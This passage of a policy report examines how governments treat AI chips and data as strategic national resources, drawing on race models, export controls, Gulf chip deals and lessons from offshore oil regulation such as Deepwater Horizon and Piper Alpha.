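In a later paper on trade in surveillance AI, the four economists found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to buy the technology from China, especially in years of domestic unrest. But privileged access to one kind of data may lose much of its value when the technology changes. The advantage from police video did not carry over to language models. The companies behind China's leading models, such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, did not grow out of police contracts. SenseTime, one of the largest facial-recognition companies, lost money in each of its first three full years on the stock market.

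### Washington takes a share

The United States has taken shares in companies and a cut of their sales, so that the government itself captures some of the gains. On 22 August 2025, Intel announced that the government would buy 433.3 million of its shares, almost 10% of the company, at $20.47 each. The $8.9 billion came from grants that the government had already awarded to Intel but not yet paid. The shares closed that day at $24.80, which gave the government a paper profit of nearly $1.9 billion, and by January 2026 the share price was more than double what the government had paid.

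Here the state seems to have pressured the company, whereas in rent-seeking the company usually courts the state. Two weeks before the announcement, President Trump had called for Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over his ties to China. Trump praised Tan after the two met and the share deal was made. These events are documented, but it is only an inference that Intel gave up the shares to protect Tan. In return, the government dropped its rights to reclaim $2.2 billion in earlier grants and to share in the profits from them. That removed one way of holding Intel to its promises, so the deal made it easier for the company to deliver late.

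In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from certain AI chips sold to China in return for export licences. Nvidia told investors later that month that the government had not published any regulation to put the arrangement into effect. The arrangement was also legally doubtful because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

In December 2025 Trump said he would allow sales of a stronger Nvidia chip, the H200, to China for a 25% share. The following month, the administration turned this into a 25% tariff on certain advanced chips entering the United States, including those made in Taiwan and bound for China. A published tariff that applies to every seller leaves less room for favours than a private bargain with two companies.

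The sums were small at first, partly because Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying the permitted chips. Nvidia sold only about $50 million of the H20, its main chip for China, in the quarter that ended in October 2025. Even if all those sales had been to China, the government's 15% share would have been $7.5 million. If Nvidia sold $10 billion of H200s to China in a year, the government would collect $2.5 billion, about 0.05% of federal revenue. The government doesn't need the money, but the arrangement could still hasten AI development by putting better chips in Chinese data centres.

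### Chips for the Gulf

In May 2025 Trump toured the Gulf with the heads of more than three dozen American companies. *'Sovereignty' Myth-Making in the AI Race* (Yew, Creasey and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) puts the resulting deals at more than $600 billion. The United Arab Emirates and the United States announced a huge data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi, and Reuters reported a preliminary agreement to let the Emirates import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. Saudi Arabia's new state-backed AI company, Humain, announced an agreement with Nvidia.

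In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised the Emirati company G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips each, subject to security and reporting requirements. G42's limit is about 7% of the yearly number Reuters had reported for the Emirates, though American companies building there could get their own licences.

Newspapers have also covered private business between Emirati investors and World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company part-owned by the Trump family. In September 2025 the New York Times reported that MGX, an Abu Dhabi-backed investment firm, had used $2 billion of World Liberty's digital dollars to invest in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The issuer of such a currency keeps the interest on the dollars backing it, which at 4% would be $80 million a year. About two weeks after World Liberty announced the transaction, the White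 House agreed to give the Emirates access to the chips. The newspaper said it had no evidence that either deal was explicitly offered in return for the other.

In January 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that, four days before Trump's inauguration, an investment vehicle backed by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, who chairs G42 and MGX, had agreed to buy 49% of World Liberty for $500 million. World Liberty denied that the deal had anything to do with chips, and Trump said he had not known about it. The White House has denied any conflict of interest.

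The two newspapers have documented these payments, but their influence on the chip decision remains an inference. The administration also had policy reasons for the agreement, such as keeping the Gulf states from turning to Chinese suppliers. If the payments did play a part, they may have led Washington to agree sooner or on easier terms than it otherwise would have. The six-month wait for direct licences suggests that officials gave the chips some scrutiny.

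### Selling sovereignty

Nvidia gains from national AI programmes whichever country leads, because it sells chips to nearly all of them. Yew and colleagues reviewed the posts tagged "sovereign" on Nvidia's blog from 2019 to December 2025 and found the company working on "sovereign AI" with more than ten countries, including India, Japan, Denmark and Switzerland. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, says that every country needs to produce its own intelligence, and has compared data to a natural resource that a country should not export for others to refine and sell back. Nvidia sells the chips used to process that data, so the resource framing is partly a sales argument.

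Yew and colleagues compare this campaign with the early history of Aramco, the Saudi oil company, which was American-owned until the kingdom nationalised it. Aramco needed the king's goodwill to keep its access to the oil, so it called its business the "Arabian-American Partnership", promised to modernise the country through science, and hired historians and political scientists to help tell that story. Its historians also produced accounts that supported the monarchy's claims to land. The arrangement gave the king authority and the company oil. Similarly, a minister who signs an agreement with Nvidia can announce national independence and Nvidia gets customers, while the country supplies the land and electricity.

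Yew and colleagues argue that the customer can remain dependent on the seller after the sale. British oil companies trained local workers to be more productive but not to run the industry themselves. Nvidia has trained more than 100,000 developers in India, and a company that learns to build with Nvidia's tools may later have to pay for them. A licence to use its software commercially starts at $4,500 per chip a year. At that list price, licences for a cluster of 10,000 chips would cost $45 million a year, in addition to the cost of the chips.

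Aramco is a less gloomy precedent than Yew and colleagues suggest, because Saudi Arabia eventually took over the company and raised production. But a government that took over an Nvidia-equipped data centre would still depend on Nvidia for its next chips, so it may find the partnership harder to leave.

The sales campaign is well documented, but its effect on the pace of AI development is inferred. Yew and colleagues study what companies say, which can't show whether a government bought more chips, or bought them earlier, than it otherwise would have. Their closest evidence comes from Japan, where Nvidia lobbied the government to generate more electricity for AI. Nvidia would benefit from faster purchases. The 2025 essay compares technology companies to arms dealers who encourage the illusion of a race.

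### Telling support from favours

Defenders of public spending on AI can reply that companies invest too little if left alone. A company that trains engineers or opens a data centre in a poor region creates benefits for others that it cannot charge for. University researchers may be unable to afford chips. In such cases a subsidy corrects a real shortfall, and a company's profit from it does not prove impropriety. The Chinese police contracts support this view up to a point, since access to public data led to new commercial products. So does Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia with cheap electricity and strong government backing, where Chinese technology companies have flocked to the data centres.

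Some of the capacity that is idle now may also be used later. Sixth Tone argues that China's idle data centres are not necessarily a sunk cost. This is more convincing for buildings and power lines than for chips, which lose value while unused.

Open competition, published terms and evidence of use can help to tell useful support from a favour.

| | Could others compete? | Were the terms public? | Is it in use? |
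|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese local data centres | Often, through tenders, but subsidies differed by province | In part | About 30 to 37% on average, over 80% at the best |
| US stake in Intel | No | Yes | Too early to judge the factories |
| US cut of chip sales to China | No: two companies negotiated it | Not at first; the later tariff is public | Few sales in 2025 |
| Chips for the Gulf | No: governments negotiated access | Only in outline | Unclear |

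Each of these signs can mislead. Officials can write a tender that only one company can win. Published terms can still be bad, and Intel's release from its earlier obligations may turn out to be an example. High utilisation is the hardest sign to fake, but governments can raise it with subsidies. Chinese cities have given companies vouchers for computing time since 2023, and in November 2025 China began to pay up to half of the electricity bill for data centres that use Chinese chips. A data centre that is full with subsidies might be empty without them, so the best evidence that a country needed it is that customers will pay what it costs to run.

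## Does treating AI inputs as strategic assets make states race?

States race partly because they see AI inputs as strategic assets, but the rivalry often seems to come first. Governments that already distrust each other start to treat chips and datasets as sources of power. When they hoard or withhold these inputs, the distrust can grow.

### How defence can look like attack

International-relations scholars call this problem the security dilemma, a term John Herz introduced in 1950. One state tries to protect itself, another feels threatened, and both spend more without becoming safer. Suppose a government doubles its stock of AI chips because it wants better hospitals and fears that foreign suppliers might cut it off. A rival can see the new data centres but not the reasons for them, and the same chips could run cyberattacks. The rival doubles its own stock, and the first government concludes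 that its fears were justified.

In 1978 Robert Jervis argued that the security dilemma is worst when attackers have the advantage and when nobody can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. Chips meet the second condition because the same cluster can serve either purpose. A strategic oil reserve mainly protects a country against supply interruptions, and other governments rarely treat it as a threat, even though it can also fuel tanks.

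It is also hard to judge who is ahead in AI. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that nobody can count AI the way they count planes or missiles, and that estimates of its abilities are often wrong. Two states may each fear that the other is about to gain a decisive lead. Some doubt that such a lead is possible. Rendall and colleagues cite James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear weapons even against extremely capable AI, and other writers who expect espionage to erase any advantage. But a state that wrongly fears a sudden attack may act rashly in a crisis.

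Frazier warns of a self-fulfilling arms race, a security dilemma over AI sovereignty. He reports that allies began to doubt American AI in joint defence projects after DOGE, a US government cost-cutting unit, rushed AI into sensitive work with little oversight. He adds that Canada grew wary of buying F-35 fighter jets that the United States would maintain. He expects the same fears to draw money and talent from health and climate research into weapons. His examples illustrate the argument but don't test it. Canada had other reasons to distrust Washington in early 2025, including tariffs and President Trump's talk of annexation.

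Talk of a race may do harm even if nobody is racing. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) treated the race narrative as a risk separate from that of an actual race. They worried that developers who feel they are competing would cut corners on safety.

### A race between two states

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple model to show how large this effect could be. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

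A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that two states have µ equal to 1 and an enmity of 1, that neither knows its own or its rival's capability, and that both have chosen a safety level of 0.9. If one lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 51%. Winning instead of losing is worth 0.9 to it, so it gains 0.009. It also adds a 1% risk of disaster in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, a loss of 0.005. The gain is larger, so it cuts its precautions, and so does its rival. They stop at a safety level of 0.5, where the gain and the loss are equal and the risk of disaster is 50%. If their enmity were 0.5, winning would be worth half as much,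 and neither would gain by cutting its precautions.

With n teams, each will choose

s = µ / (e · n)

or full safety if this comes to more than 1. The risk of disaster is 1 − s.

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that knowledge makes the race more dangerous. If both states know who is ahead, a leader with only a narrow advantage has to skimp on precautions to stay in front. For two states with µ equal to 1, the risks of disaster are:

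| Enmity | Nobody knows any state's capability | Everyone knows both states' capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 0.75 | 33% | 56% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 42% |

This is consistent with the security dilemma, in which uncertainty is dangerous, because the two theories concern different dangers. A state that knows exactly how far ahead its rival is may be less likely to start a war by mistake but more likely to release an AI system too soon.

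### What the framing could change

A resource framing would most obviously change the enmity term. A minister who expects to buy AI from whichever country builds it sees little to lose if a rival builds it first. She sees much more to lose if she thinks the rival will withhold it, as an oil exporter can withhold oil. In the two-state example without information, increasing enmity from 0.5 to 1 raises the risk of disaster from zero to 50%.

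But that jump depends on the value of µ. A larger µ means capability matters more and cutting corners matters less. If µ is 2, the two states take full precautions even at an enmity of 1. So a government that believes chips decide everything should be more careful, because it gains little by skipping tests. Nobody has measured µ or the enmity between real governments, so the model shows whether each factor raises or lowers the risk but can't predict the actual risk.

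Treating AI as a national resource could also change the number of competing teams. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, four companies with an enmity of 0.5 face a 50% risk, the same as two states with an enmity of 1. If two governments merged the four companies into two national projects, enmity could therefore double without raising the risk. Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge, though they meant mergers that also build trust.

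The model assumes a single prize, which describes resources poorly. Norway's oil does not make Britain's worthless. A country that treats compute as a resource can stop buying once it has enough, but one that believes the first to build superhuman AI will dominate the world has to be first. Politicians tend to mix the two ideas, but some of the most urgent American statements are about the prize. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks. Rendall and colleagues also quote Trump's claim that whoever wins AI wins.

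Some officials openly accept the model's trade-off. Pete Hegseth, who runs the US defence department, has ordered the military to integrate AI into various systems. According to Lawfare, a site on law and national security, he said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means making AI pursue the goals people intend. Hegseth was willing to give up some safety for speed, but his stated reason was a military race, which would apply even if nobody had compared compute to a resource like oil.

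### Withholding chips from a rival

Governments act most clearly on the idea that compute is strategic when they deny it to others. In 2022 the United States began restricting exports of advanced chips to China and Russia. The Netherlands, Japan, Britain and Canada later adopted their own controls, and the United States went on to limit American investment in Chinese AI and sales of Americans' personal data. Aaronson (2025), in *The Dangers of AI Nationalism and Beggar-Thy-Neighbour Policies*, can think of no other case in which one country has denied another so many of the inputs to a product. The economist Joan Robinson used "beggar-thy-neighbour" in the 1930s to describe policies that benefit one nation at the expense of the rest.

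The race model contains an argument for such controls. When everyone knows who is ahead, the leader's level of safety is its lead over the second team divided by its enmity. A lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5 give a safety level of 0.6. If export controls doubled the lead, the leader could take full precautions. But if they also doubled the enmity, its safety level would still be 0.6. Whether controls make a race safer therefore depends on whether they slow the rival more than they antagonise it, and on whether the leader uses its advantage for safety.

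Chinese companies' shortage of advanced chips suggests that US export controls have slowed them somewhat. The controls may have slowed Americans too. Aaronson cites a World Bank study that found US export controls reduced innovation in both countries.

The controls have also strengthened China's wish for independence. A 2022 directive, known as Document 79, requires state-owned companies in finance, energy and other sectors to replace foreign software by 2027 and report their progress every quarter. Chinese cities give companies computing vouchers partly in response to the higher costs the controls caused. Zhang Yunquan, a computer scientist and political adviser, illustrated the security dilemma when he warned that China might be "sanctioned and suppressed" if it fell behind in sovereign AI.

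But this ambition predates the controls. Aaronson says China made AI a national priority in 2015 and published a plan to build up its own AI industry in 2017. American officials then came to see the plan as a security problem. Since then, China has mostly been replacing American supplies, as a country worried about its oil imports would. Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

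In the United States, fear of a race seems to have come before interest in chips. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that after ChatGPT's release in 2022, some Biden officials became convinced that AI matching human abilities was close and would give lasting dominance to whoever built it first. They settled on chips as the way to stop China from winning. On this account, compute became a strategic asset because Washington thought it was in a race.

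He and Heeks (2025), in *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative*, find an influence in the opposite direction. After reviewing academic and policy writing, they attribute the cold-war framing largely to officials and commentators who see AI as key to national security because it has both civilian and military uses. Seeing AI as strategic can therefore increase the sense of rivalry, although their finding is about AI as a whole, not chips or data in particular.

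### What the diffusion rule did to other countries' plans

The Biden administration's diffusion rule would have capped chip sales to even some friendly countries. Only 18 countries, including Britain, France and Germany, were in a top tier with largely unrestricted access. Frazier, writing while the rule still stood, thought it would push other states to build their own AI.

The Trump administration withdrew the rule before the caps took effect, so nobody can know how the capped countries would have reacted in the long run. But fear of the caps cannot explain some of the most ambitious national projects. France was in the top tier when it used the Paris summit to promote Mistral. South Korea had also been in the top tier, and it announced its $75 billion programme a month after the rule was withdrawn. Both governments may have reasoned that a country willing to ration chips once could do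 so again, though both also had economic reasons to build at home.

The rule would have slowed construction in the Gulf, where the United Arab Emirates faced a cap, and its withdrawal sped construction up. In the month that Washington withdrew the rule, the American and Emirati governments reportedly reached their preliminary agreement on 500,000 chips a year. American officials regarded compute as a strategic asset both when they planned to ration it and when they decided to sell it, so we can't predict from that framing alone whether AI development will speed up or slow down.

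Frazier prefers agreements that make sharing the default, so that a state has to justify withholding a technology. Members that accepted more transparency and inspections would get access to more advanced technology. In the race model's terms, this should lower enmity, but members would also learn from the inspections how far along the others are.

### Most countries are not competing for the lead

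The governments that most often describe AI inputs as national resources mostly aren't the ones racing hardest, which is evidence against the idea that such language makes states race. Aaronson observes that the governments that talk most about data sovereignty, including India, South Africa and the European Union, only partly overlap with those pursuing AI nationalism, her term for policies that favour a nation's own AI at the expense of others. She puts the United States, China and the European Union in the second group. India has called control of its data "non-negotiable", yet its Economic Survey advises against chasing frontier models. The United States regularly complains about other countries' rules on keeping data within their borders, but it has done more than anyone to deny a rival the inputs to AI.

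The comparison isn't entirely fair, because countries may talk about sovereignty because they are behind. India might race if it could afford to. Aaronson also finds that most countries have not adopted nationalist AI policies, and that the countries that have adopted them tend to be wealthy and already strong in AI.

Few countries besides the United States and China could race for the frontier. Those two together hosted about nine tenths of the world's high-performance AI compute in 2025. In the race model, a team with no chance of winning doesn't affect anyone's choices, so a national language model in Switzerland or Thailand should not lead developers in California to skip tests. *The Great AI Game*, a paper from oiip, an Austrian institute for international affairs, argues that other countries are in a different competition. They can get AI that is good enough for their purposes without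 building frontier models, because openly available models have repeatedly caught up with the leading ones within months.

This could change if countries began to judge themselves by their share of the world's AI power. In *AI Sovereignty*, Clancy and Naugle (2026) show how this might happen with a causal-loop diagram, a chart whose arrows show which quantities push others up or down. In their diagram, arms races might follow if governments base their decisions on how their AI power compares with an adversary's. This is a hypothesis. Clancy and Naugle assume that AI will become an instrument of national power and lead to strategic competition, and they have not yet turned the diagram into a simulation.

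Their diagram does help explain why wanting to race may not be enough. A country needs chips, electricity, water, data and skilled workers, and some take longer to acquire than others. A country that buys chips quickly may then wait years for the electricity to run them.

Clancy and Naugle also propose measuring AI sovereignty as the share of a nation's computing power that comes from its own sources. A country with 2 units of its own and 8 from abroad would score 20%. Giving up the foreign computing power would raise its score to 100% but leave it with a fifth of the computing power it had before. A government that pursued sovereignty by this measure could slow its own AI development considerably.

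### Companies pay for most of the race

Private companies spend far more on AI than governments do. *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (Fortune, October 2026) reported that Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending for the year, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. South Korea's whole programme is about a third the size of Amazon's plan for that year.

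Private investment in AI already far exceeded government spending in the US in 2024. American companies attracted $109.1 billion of private AI investment that year, according to *Neglecting the Sustainability of AI is Fuelling a Global AI Arms Race* (Bakhtiarifard, Tözün and colleagues, 2026). By Aaronson's figures, the US government spent an estimated $3.1 billion on AI research and development, or about one dollar for every $35 of private investment. Counting military purchases and tax breaks would narrow the gap but not close it. The Chinese state plays a larger part, but Alibaba's three-year, $52 billion plan is still more than six times the size of China's $8 billion national fund for the AI industry.

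These companies would compete even if governments didn't treat chips as strategic assets, because each expects to lose customers if it falls behind. Bakhtiarifard and colleagues nevertheless say that calls for AI sovereignty are in some cases directly fuelling the race. They list large public and private investments from a single year, which shows that spending rose but not that the calls caused it.

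Governments can still influence how fast companies build privately funded data centres, through permits, power lines and export licences. Companies know this, and some promote the race themselves. In August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called for measures that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals", as Rendall and colleagues report. The legal paper *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that officials and AI companies use national-security language mainly to resist regulation. If so, this language may help win political support for a race that commercial competition had already started.

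### Testing the framing on people

Several experiments have tested how people respond to talk of AI rivalry, but none seems to have tested the comparison with oil or minerals, or measured what national policymakers decide in response.

The best-known early survey experiment is in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, a chapter of GovAI's 2019 survey of Americans by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe. They told all respondents that leading analysts believed an AI arms race with China was beginning. Some respondents then read a short article with one of three messages: that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead, that a race could lead to a catastrophic war, or that a race risked such a war and AI should serve all of humanity. The message warning only of war, which quoted Elon Musk, reduced agreement with more military investment in AI by 27%. The other messages, including the call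 to stay ahead, had little effect.

The control group had also heard that a race was beginning, so the experiment can't show the effect of hearing that news. It does show that the race framing can backfire on those who want to speed up, because a race also sounds dangerous. Respondents did not see competition and cooperation as opposites, since whether they wanted more military investment barely predicted whether they wanted to work with China.

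An experiment in China comes closer to the resource question. Lee, Larsen and Wu (2025), in *US-China Tech Decoupling Increases Willingness to Share Personal Data in China*, reminded some internet users of the AI competition with the United States or of American sanctions on Chinese technology companies. These users became more willing to share personal data with private companies and more likely to see data as a key input to Chinese companies' success in AI. Lee and colleagues think nationalism explains the effect, which was stronger among men and college-educated people.

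This is direct evidence that rivalry can lead people to think of data as a national resource and to care less about their privacy. It fits Transformer's account of how Washington came to focus on chips. The researchers varied the rivalry and measured the attitude to data, so the experiment doesn't show that thinking of data as a resource makes anyone more eager to race.

Legislators may be less swayed by talk of an AI race than critics of the race fear. In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff emailed about 7,300 US state legislators an invitation to a webinar on AI (*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*, 2024). Some emails told a story about competition with China, and others told one about a man whom police had wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. Stories raised engagement by 30% compared with an email that only described the organisation behind the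 webinar, but the story about China drew no more interest than the story about the arrest. However, Schiff and Schiff measured clicks and sign-ups, which may not predict whether a legislator votes for faster AI development. The study also covered only state legislators, who don't handle defence or foreign policy.

Opinion polls suggest that voters are not forcing governments to hurry, and that the public in the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, wants a more cautious race than the current one. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 72% of Americans rated the importance of US leadership in AI at 6 or higher on a ten-point scale. But Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* describes an April 2026 poll in which most voters preferred stricter rules even if China might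 take the lead. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that respondents in seven countries also favoured safety over innovation on average, and that support for regulating AI was highest in China, Britain and the United States.

### Do states fight over oil?

Governments have treated oil as a strategic asset for more than a century, but the political scientist Emily Meierding argues in her 2020 book *The Oil Wars Myth* that they have very rarely gone to war to seize it. If she is right, treating a resource as strategic isn't enough by itself to make states hostile. She explains that an invader may wreck the wells it wants, face local resistance, provoke other countries and fail to attract investment from oil companies. She attributes even Iraq's 1990 invasion of Kuwait partly to Saddam Hussein's fear of the United States, and not simply to a desire for Kuwaiti oil.

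In his 2013 article *Fueling the Fire*, Jeff Colgan finds a stronger link between oil and war, but greed for other countries' oil is only one of the causes he considers. He links between a quarter and a half of wars between states since 1973 to oil in some way. For example, oil income can free an aggressive leader from answering to his people, or pay for rebels in a neighbouring country. He finds that oil states with revolutionary governments are especially likely to start conflicts. Most of these causes depend on large oil revenues, so they should matter little for countries that have to import their chips.

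Chip factories would be even harder to seize than oil wells, because Taiwan's factories depend on foreign machines, software and engineers that a conqueror could lose. China claims Taiwan for reasons that have nothing to do with chips, but Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis over the island more likely to end in war. Attackers can also destroy compute they cannot capture. Clancy and Naugle note that Iran has already targeted data centres with drones.

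The most worrying precedent from oil is the 1941 US embargo on Japan, which bought most of its oil from the United States and had about two years' supply in reserve. Within months Japan went to war with the United States and seized the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies. Meierding accepts that Japan attacked the islands for their oil, though as part of a wider war it was already fighting in Asia.

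A chip embargo puts a country under less immediate pressure than an oil embargo. Japan's navy used up oil reserves every day and would eventually have had to stop operating. China's existing chips keep working, and it can make more of its own, though not the best ones, so it has time to look for other suppliers, improve its factories or negotiate. The pressure would be greater if Chinese leaders believed that AI would soon give the United States a permanent advantage, because falling behind for even a few years might then look as dangerous as running out of oil did to Japan.

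## Does a government with a stake in AI regulate it less strictly?

A government with a stake in an industry sometimes regulates it less strictly, but the money it earns is seldom the main reason. In US offshore oil, politicians who wanted more production probably did more to weaken oversight than the officials who collected the royalties. AI policy in 2025 and 2026 looks similar, since officials who relaxed rules mostly talked about rivals and costs and rarely about nationally owned assets.

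### An agency that collected royalties and inspected rigs

Until 2010 a single US agency, the Minerals Management Service, leased out the seabed, collected royalties and regulated safety on oil rigs. James Watt, President Reagan's interior secretary, founded it in 1982 because the US Geological Survey, which had collected the royalties until then, was failing to collect hundreds of millions of dollars a year. By 2010 the agency was collecting about $13 billion a year, according to the Department of the Interior's *Salazar Divides MMS's Three Conflicting Missions* (2010).

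On 20 April 2010 a well blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico. The explosion killed 11 workers, and about 4.9 million barrels of oil escaped. A month later Ken Salazar, then interior secretary, ordered the Minerals Management Service to be broken up because he said its missions conflicted.

Honigsberg (2011), in *Conflict of Interest That Led to the Gulf Oil Disaster*, argues that the disaster began in May 1982, when Interior Secretary James Watt put the agency that collected royalties in charge of offshore safety as well. From 1993 the agency could fund some of its work from the revenue it collected, and after 1998 that revenue often covered 40 to 50% of its discretionary budget. It had only 60 inspectors for 3,795 production platforms in the Gulf, or about one for every 63.

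The conflict of interest can't fully explain the shortage of inspectors, because the same agency had ten inspectors for just 23 facilities off the Pacific coast.

### What the investigators blamed

In January 2011, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, appointed by President Obama, traced the blowout to mistakes by BP, its contractor Halliburton and the rig's owner, Transocean. The commission listed nine decisions that raised the risk even though a safer alternative was available, and seven of them saved time. BP, for example, skipped a test of the cement that sealed the well, and the crew carried on after a pressure test gave troubling results. The commission's chairmen told Congress that the companies had saved significant time and money, whether or not they meant to (Graham and Reilly, 2011, *Testimony of Senator Bob Graham and the Honorable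 William Reilly*).

The government had no rule for conducting the pressure test that the crew misread. The Commission partly blamed such gaps on the agency's mixed duties. Politicians who wanted lease revenue and companies that wanted quick permits pushed the agency to put development ahead of safety. According to the Commission's full report, quoted in Safety+Health's *Blame to go around*, the agency had a "built-in incentive to promote offshore drilling" from its creation.

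Other causes had little to do with royalties. The agency's budget for leasing and regulation stayed flat or fell for twenty years while deepwater production boomed, and its staff lacked the expertise to keep up. Companies resisted a rule requiring them to write safety management plans, and the government adopted it only after the disaster. When the agency proposed to collect more data on accidents, the White House budget office agreed with the industry that this would cost too much. The agency also had a legal duty to promote "expeditious and orderly development" of offshore oil while protecting safety, so its officials would have faced a conflict even if another body had collected the royalties.

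### The case against blaming the royalties

Carrigan, in *Reform in Real Time*, doubts that collecting royalties did much to weaken safety regulation. The royalty collectors worked in Colorado and most of the safety staff in Louisiana, and the two groups shared information so poorly that royalty collection suffered. A 2008 scandal involved employees on the royalty side, who accepted gifts from oil companies and in two cases had sexual relationships with industry contacts.

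Carrigan puts more weight on pressure from Congress, presidents and the public. Between 1982 and 1995, the agency's staff testified at 22 congressional hearings on offshore regulation. Between 1996 and 2009, they testified at only one, which was mainly about drilling on land. In a Gallup poll in March 2010, Americans favoured putting energy production before the environment by seven points. In May, with oil still pouring into the Gulf, they favoured the environment by 16 points, but by the following March they favoured energy again, by nine.

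In 1995 Congress waived royalties on many new deepwater leases to encourage drilling. A government that mainly wanted money would have been less willing to waive them. Congress seems to have wanted the oil itself, as Watt had when he set out to end the country's dependence on the Middle East. This weakens the theory that royalties corrupted the regulator, but it supports the broader claim that governments regulate a resource less strictly when they see it as a national one. The belief that the nation needed its oil affected the regulator through laws, budgets and a lack of critical questions, and a separate royalty office would not have changed that.

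Carrigan's argument is less convincing about leasing. The staff who leased out the seabed worked closely with those who regulated safety, so a conflict between the two duties could have done harm even if royalties did not. He has also found that US agencies with both regulatory and other duties perform worse on average, according to The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (2011). He thinks this may be partly because such agencies are hard to coordinate.

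### Half of the split survives

Salazar replaced the agency with three bodies, one each for leasing, safety and revenue. The revenue office separated within months, but the leasing and safety bureaus did not split until October 2011. Even then they shared a New Orleans office and a computer system, and a senior official said that staff could "walk down the hall" to settle a problem. Both bureaus reported to the same assistant secretary.

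The commissioners had wanted a more independent safety agency. They recommended a director with a technical background and a term of five or six years, so that no single president would control the post. They also recommended funding the agency through industry fees, and asked Congress to put the new structure into law. Salazar had ordered his split as secretary, and a later secretary could reverse it.

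Doug Burgum's order of 10 July 2026, the Department of the Interior's *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, merged the leasing and safety bureaus into one agency but left the revenue office separate. He cited duplicated management and computer systems, and said the merger would help advance the administration's "energy dominance and critical minerals priorities". The order attributes the 2010 disaster mainly to the companies, not to the old agency's structure. The commission also blamed the companies for the immediate causes, but it found that the agency's mixed duties had weakened the agency.

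*Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* (Stevenson, 2026) reports that former investigators of offshore regulation had warned that a merger could harm safety oversight. Senior Democrats asked for a probe two days before Burgum signed the order, according to *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization* (Northey and Stevenson, 2026).

The Department of the Interior's *Transition to the Marine Minerals Administration* promises "No Regulatory Rollbacks" during the merger. On 3 August, however, the department proposed, through the new agency, looser safety rules for exploratory drilling in the Arctic. Officials justified the proposal in terms of national resources. The press release, reprinted in Oil & Gas Online's *Department Of The Interior Proposes Targeted Updates To Arctic Exploratory Drilling Rule*, says that America must make full use of Alaska's resources for the nation's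 benefit and security.

The merger did not cause this proposal, though. It was the Trump administration's second attempt, and the first came while the bureaus were still separate (Anchondo, 2026, *Interior moves to ease Obama-era Arctic drilling requirements*). Later that month, the new agency's acting director, Matt Giacona, was preparing to leave for Halliburton (Patteson, 2026, *Trump's head of offshore leasing leaving for Halliburton*). His move shows how close the agency's leaders can be to the firms they regulate, though it does not prove that he favoured Halliburton while in office.

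It is hard to tell whether the split made drilling safer while it lasted, because the government also introduced stricter rules on well design, blowout preventers and safety management after the disaster. Any fall in accidents could be due to those rules.

### Britain gave safety to another minister

Britain separated the two duties more thoroughly. On 6 July 1988, explosions and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, and killed 167 men. The Department of Energy was then responsible for both oil production and offshore safety. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the inquiry, recommended a single safety regulator within the Health and Safety Executive, which already regulated workplaces on land. In April 1991, Britain set up the new division and moved responsibility for it from the energy secretary to the employment secretary (Barrell, 1992), so the minister responsible for oil production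 no longer supervised the safety inspectors.

Cullen does not seem to have blamed the conflict of interest. When the energy secretary, John Wakeham, presented the report to Parliament in November 1990, he said that Cullen had found no evidence that the department put production before safety, and had not based the move on the need for independence, according to Hansard (1990), the record of parliamentary debates. Wakeham was defending his own department, though he was also accepting all of the report's recommendations.

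The opposition's spokesman, Frank Dobson, blamed neglect. He said the department had employed eight full-time field inspectors for 217 installations, and that nine of the 46 jobs in the safety section were vacant. Wakeham answered that the number of inspectors had doubled to 60 since 1980, so the two men must have been counting different people. He admitted that the department had struggled to recruit, and said it had raised pay by 23% to attract more staff.

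Cullen also changed what the regulator did. Inspectors had found faults on Piper Alpha, and its operator, Occidental, had been in court over some of them, but nobody had looked hard enough at how the company managed safety. Under the new system, each operator had to write a "safety case" that identified an installation's main hazards and explained how it would control them. A new platform could not start work until the regulator had accepted its safety case. A frontier AI developer could likewise submit a safety case before releasing a model, but the regulator would need people able to judge it.

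### Norway's division of labour

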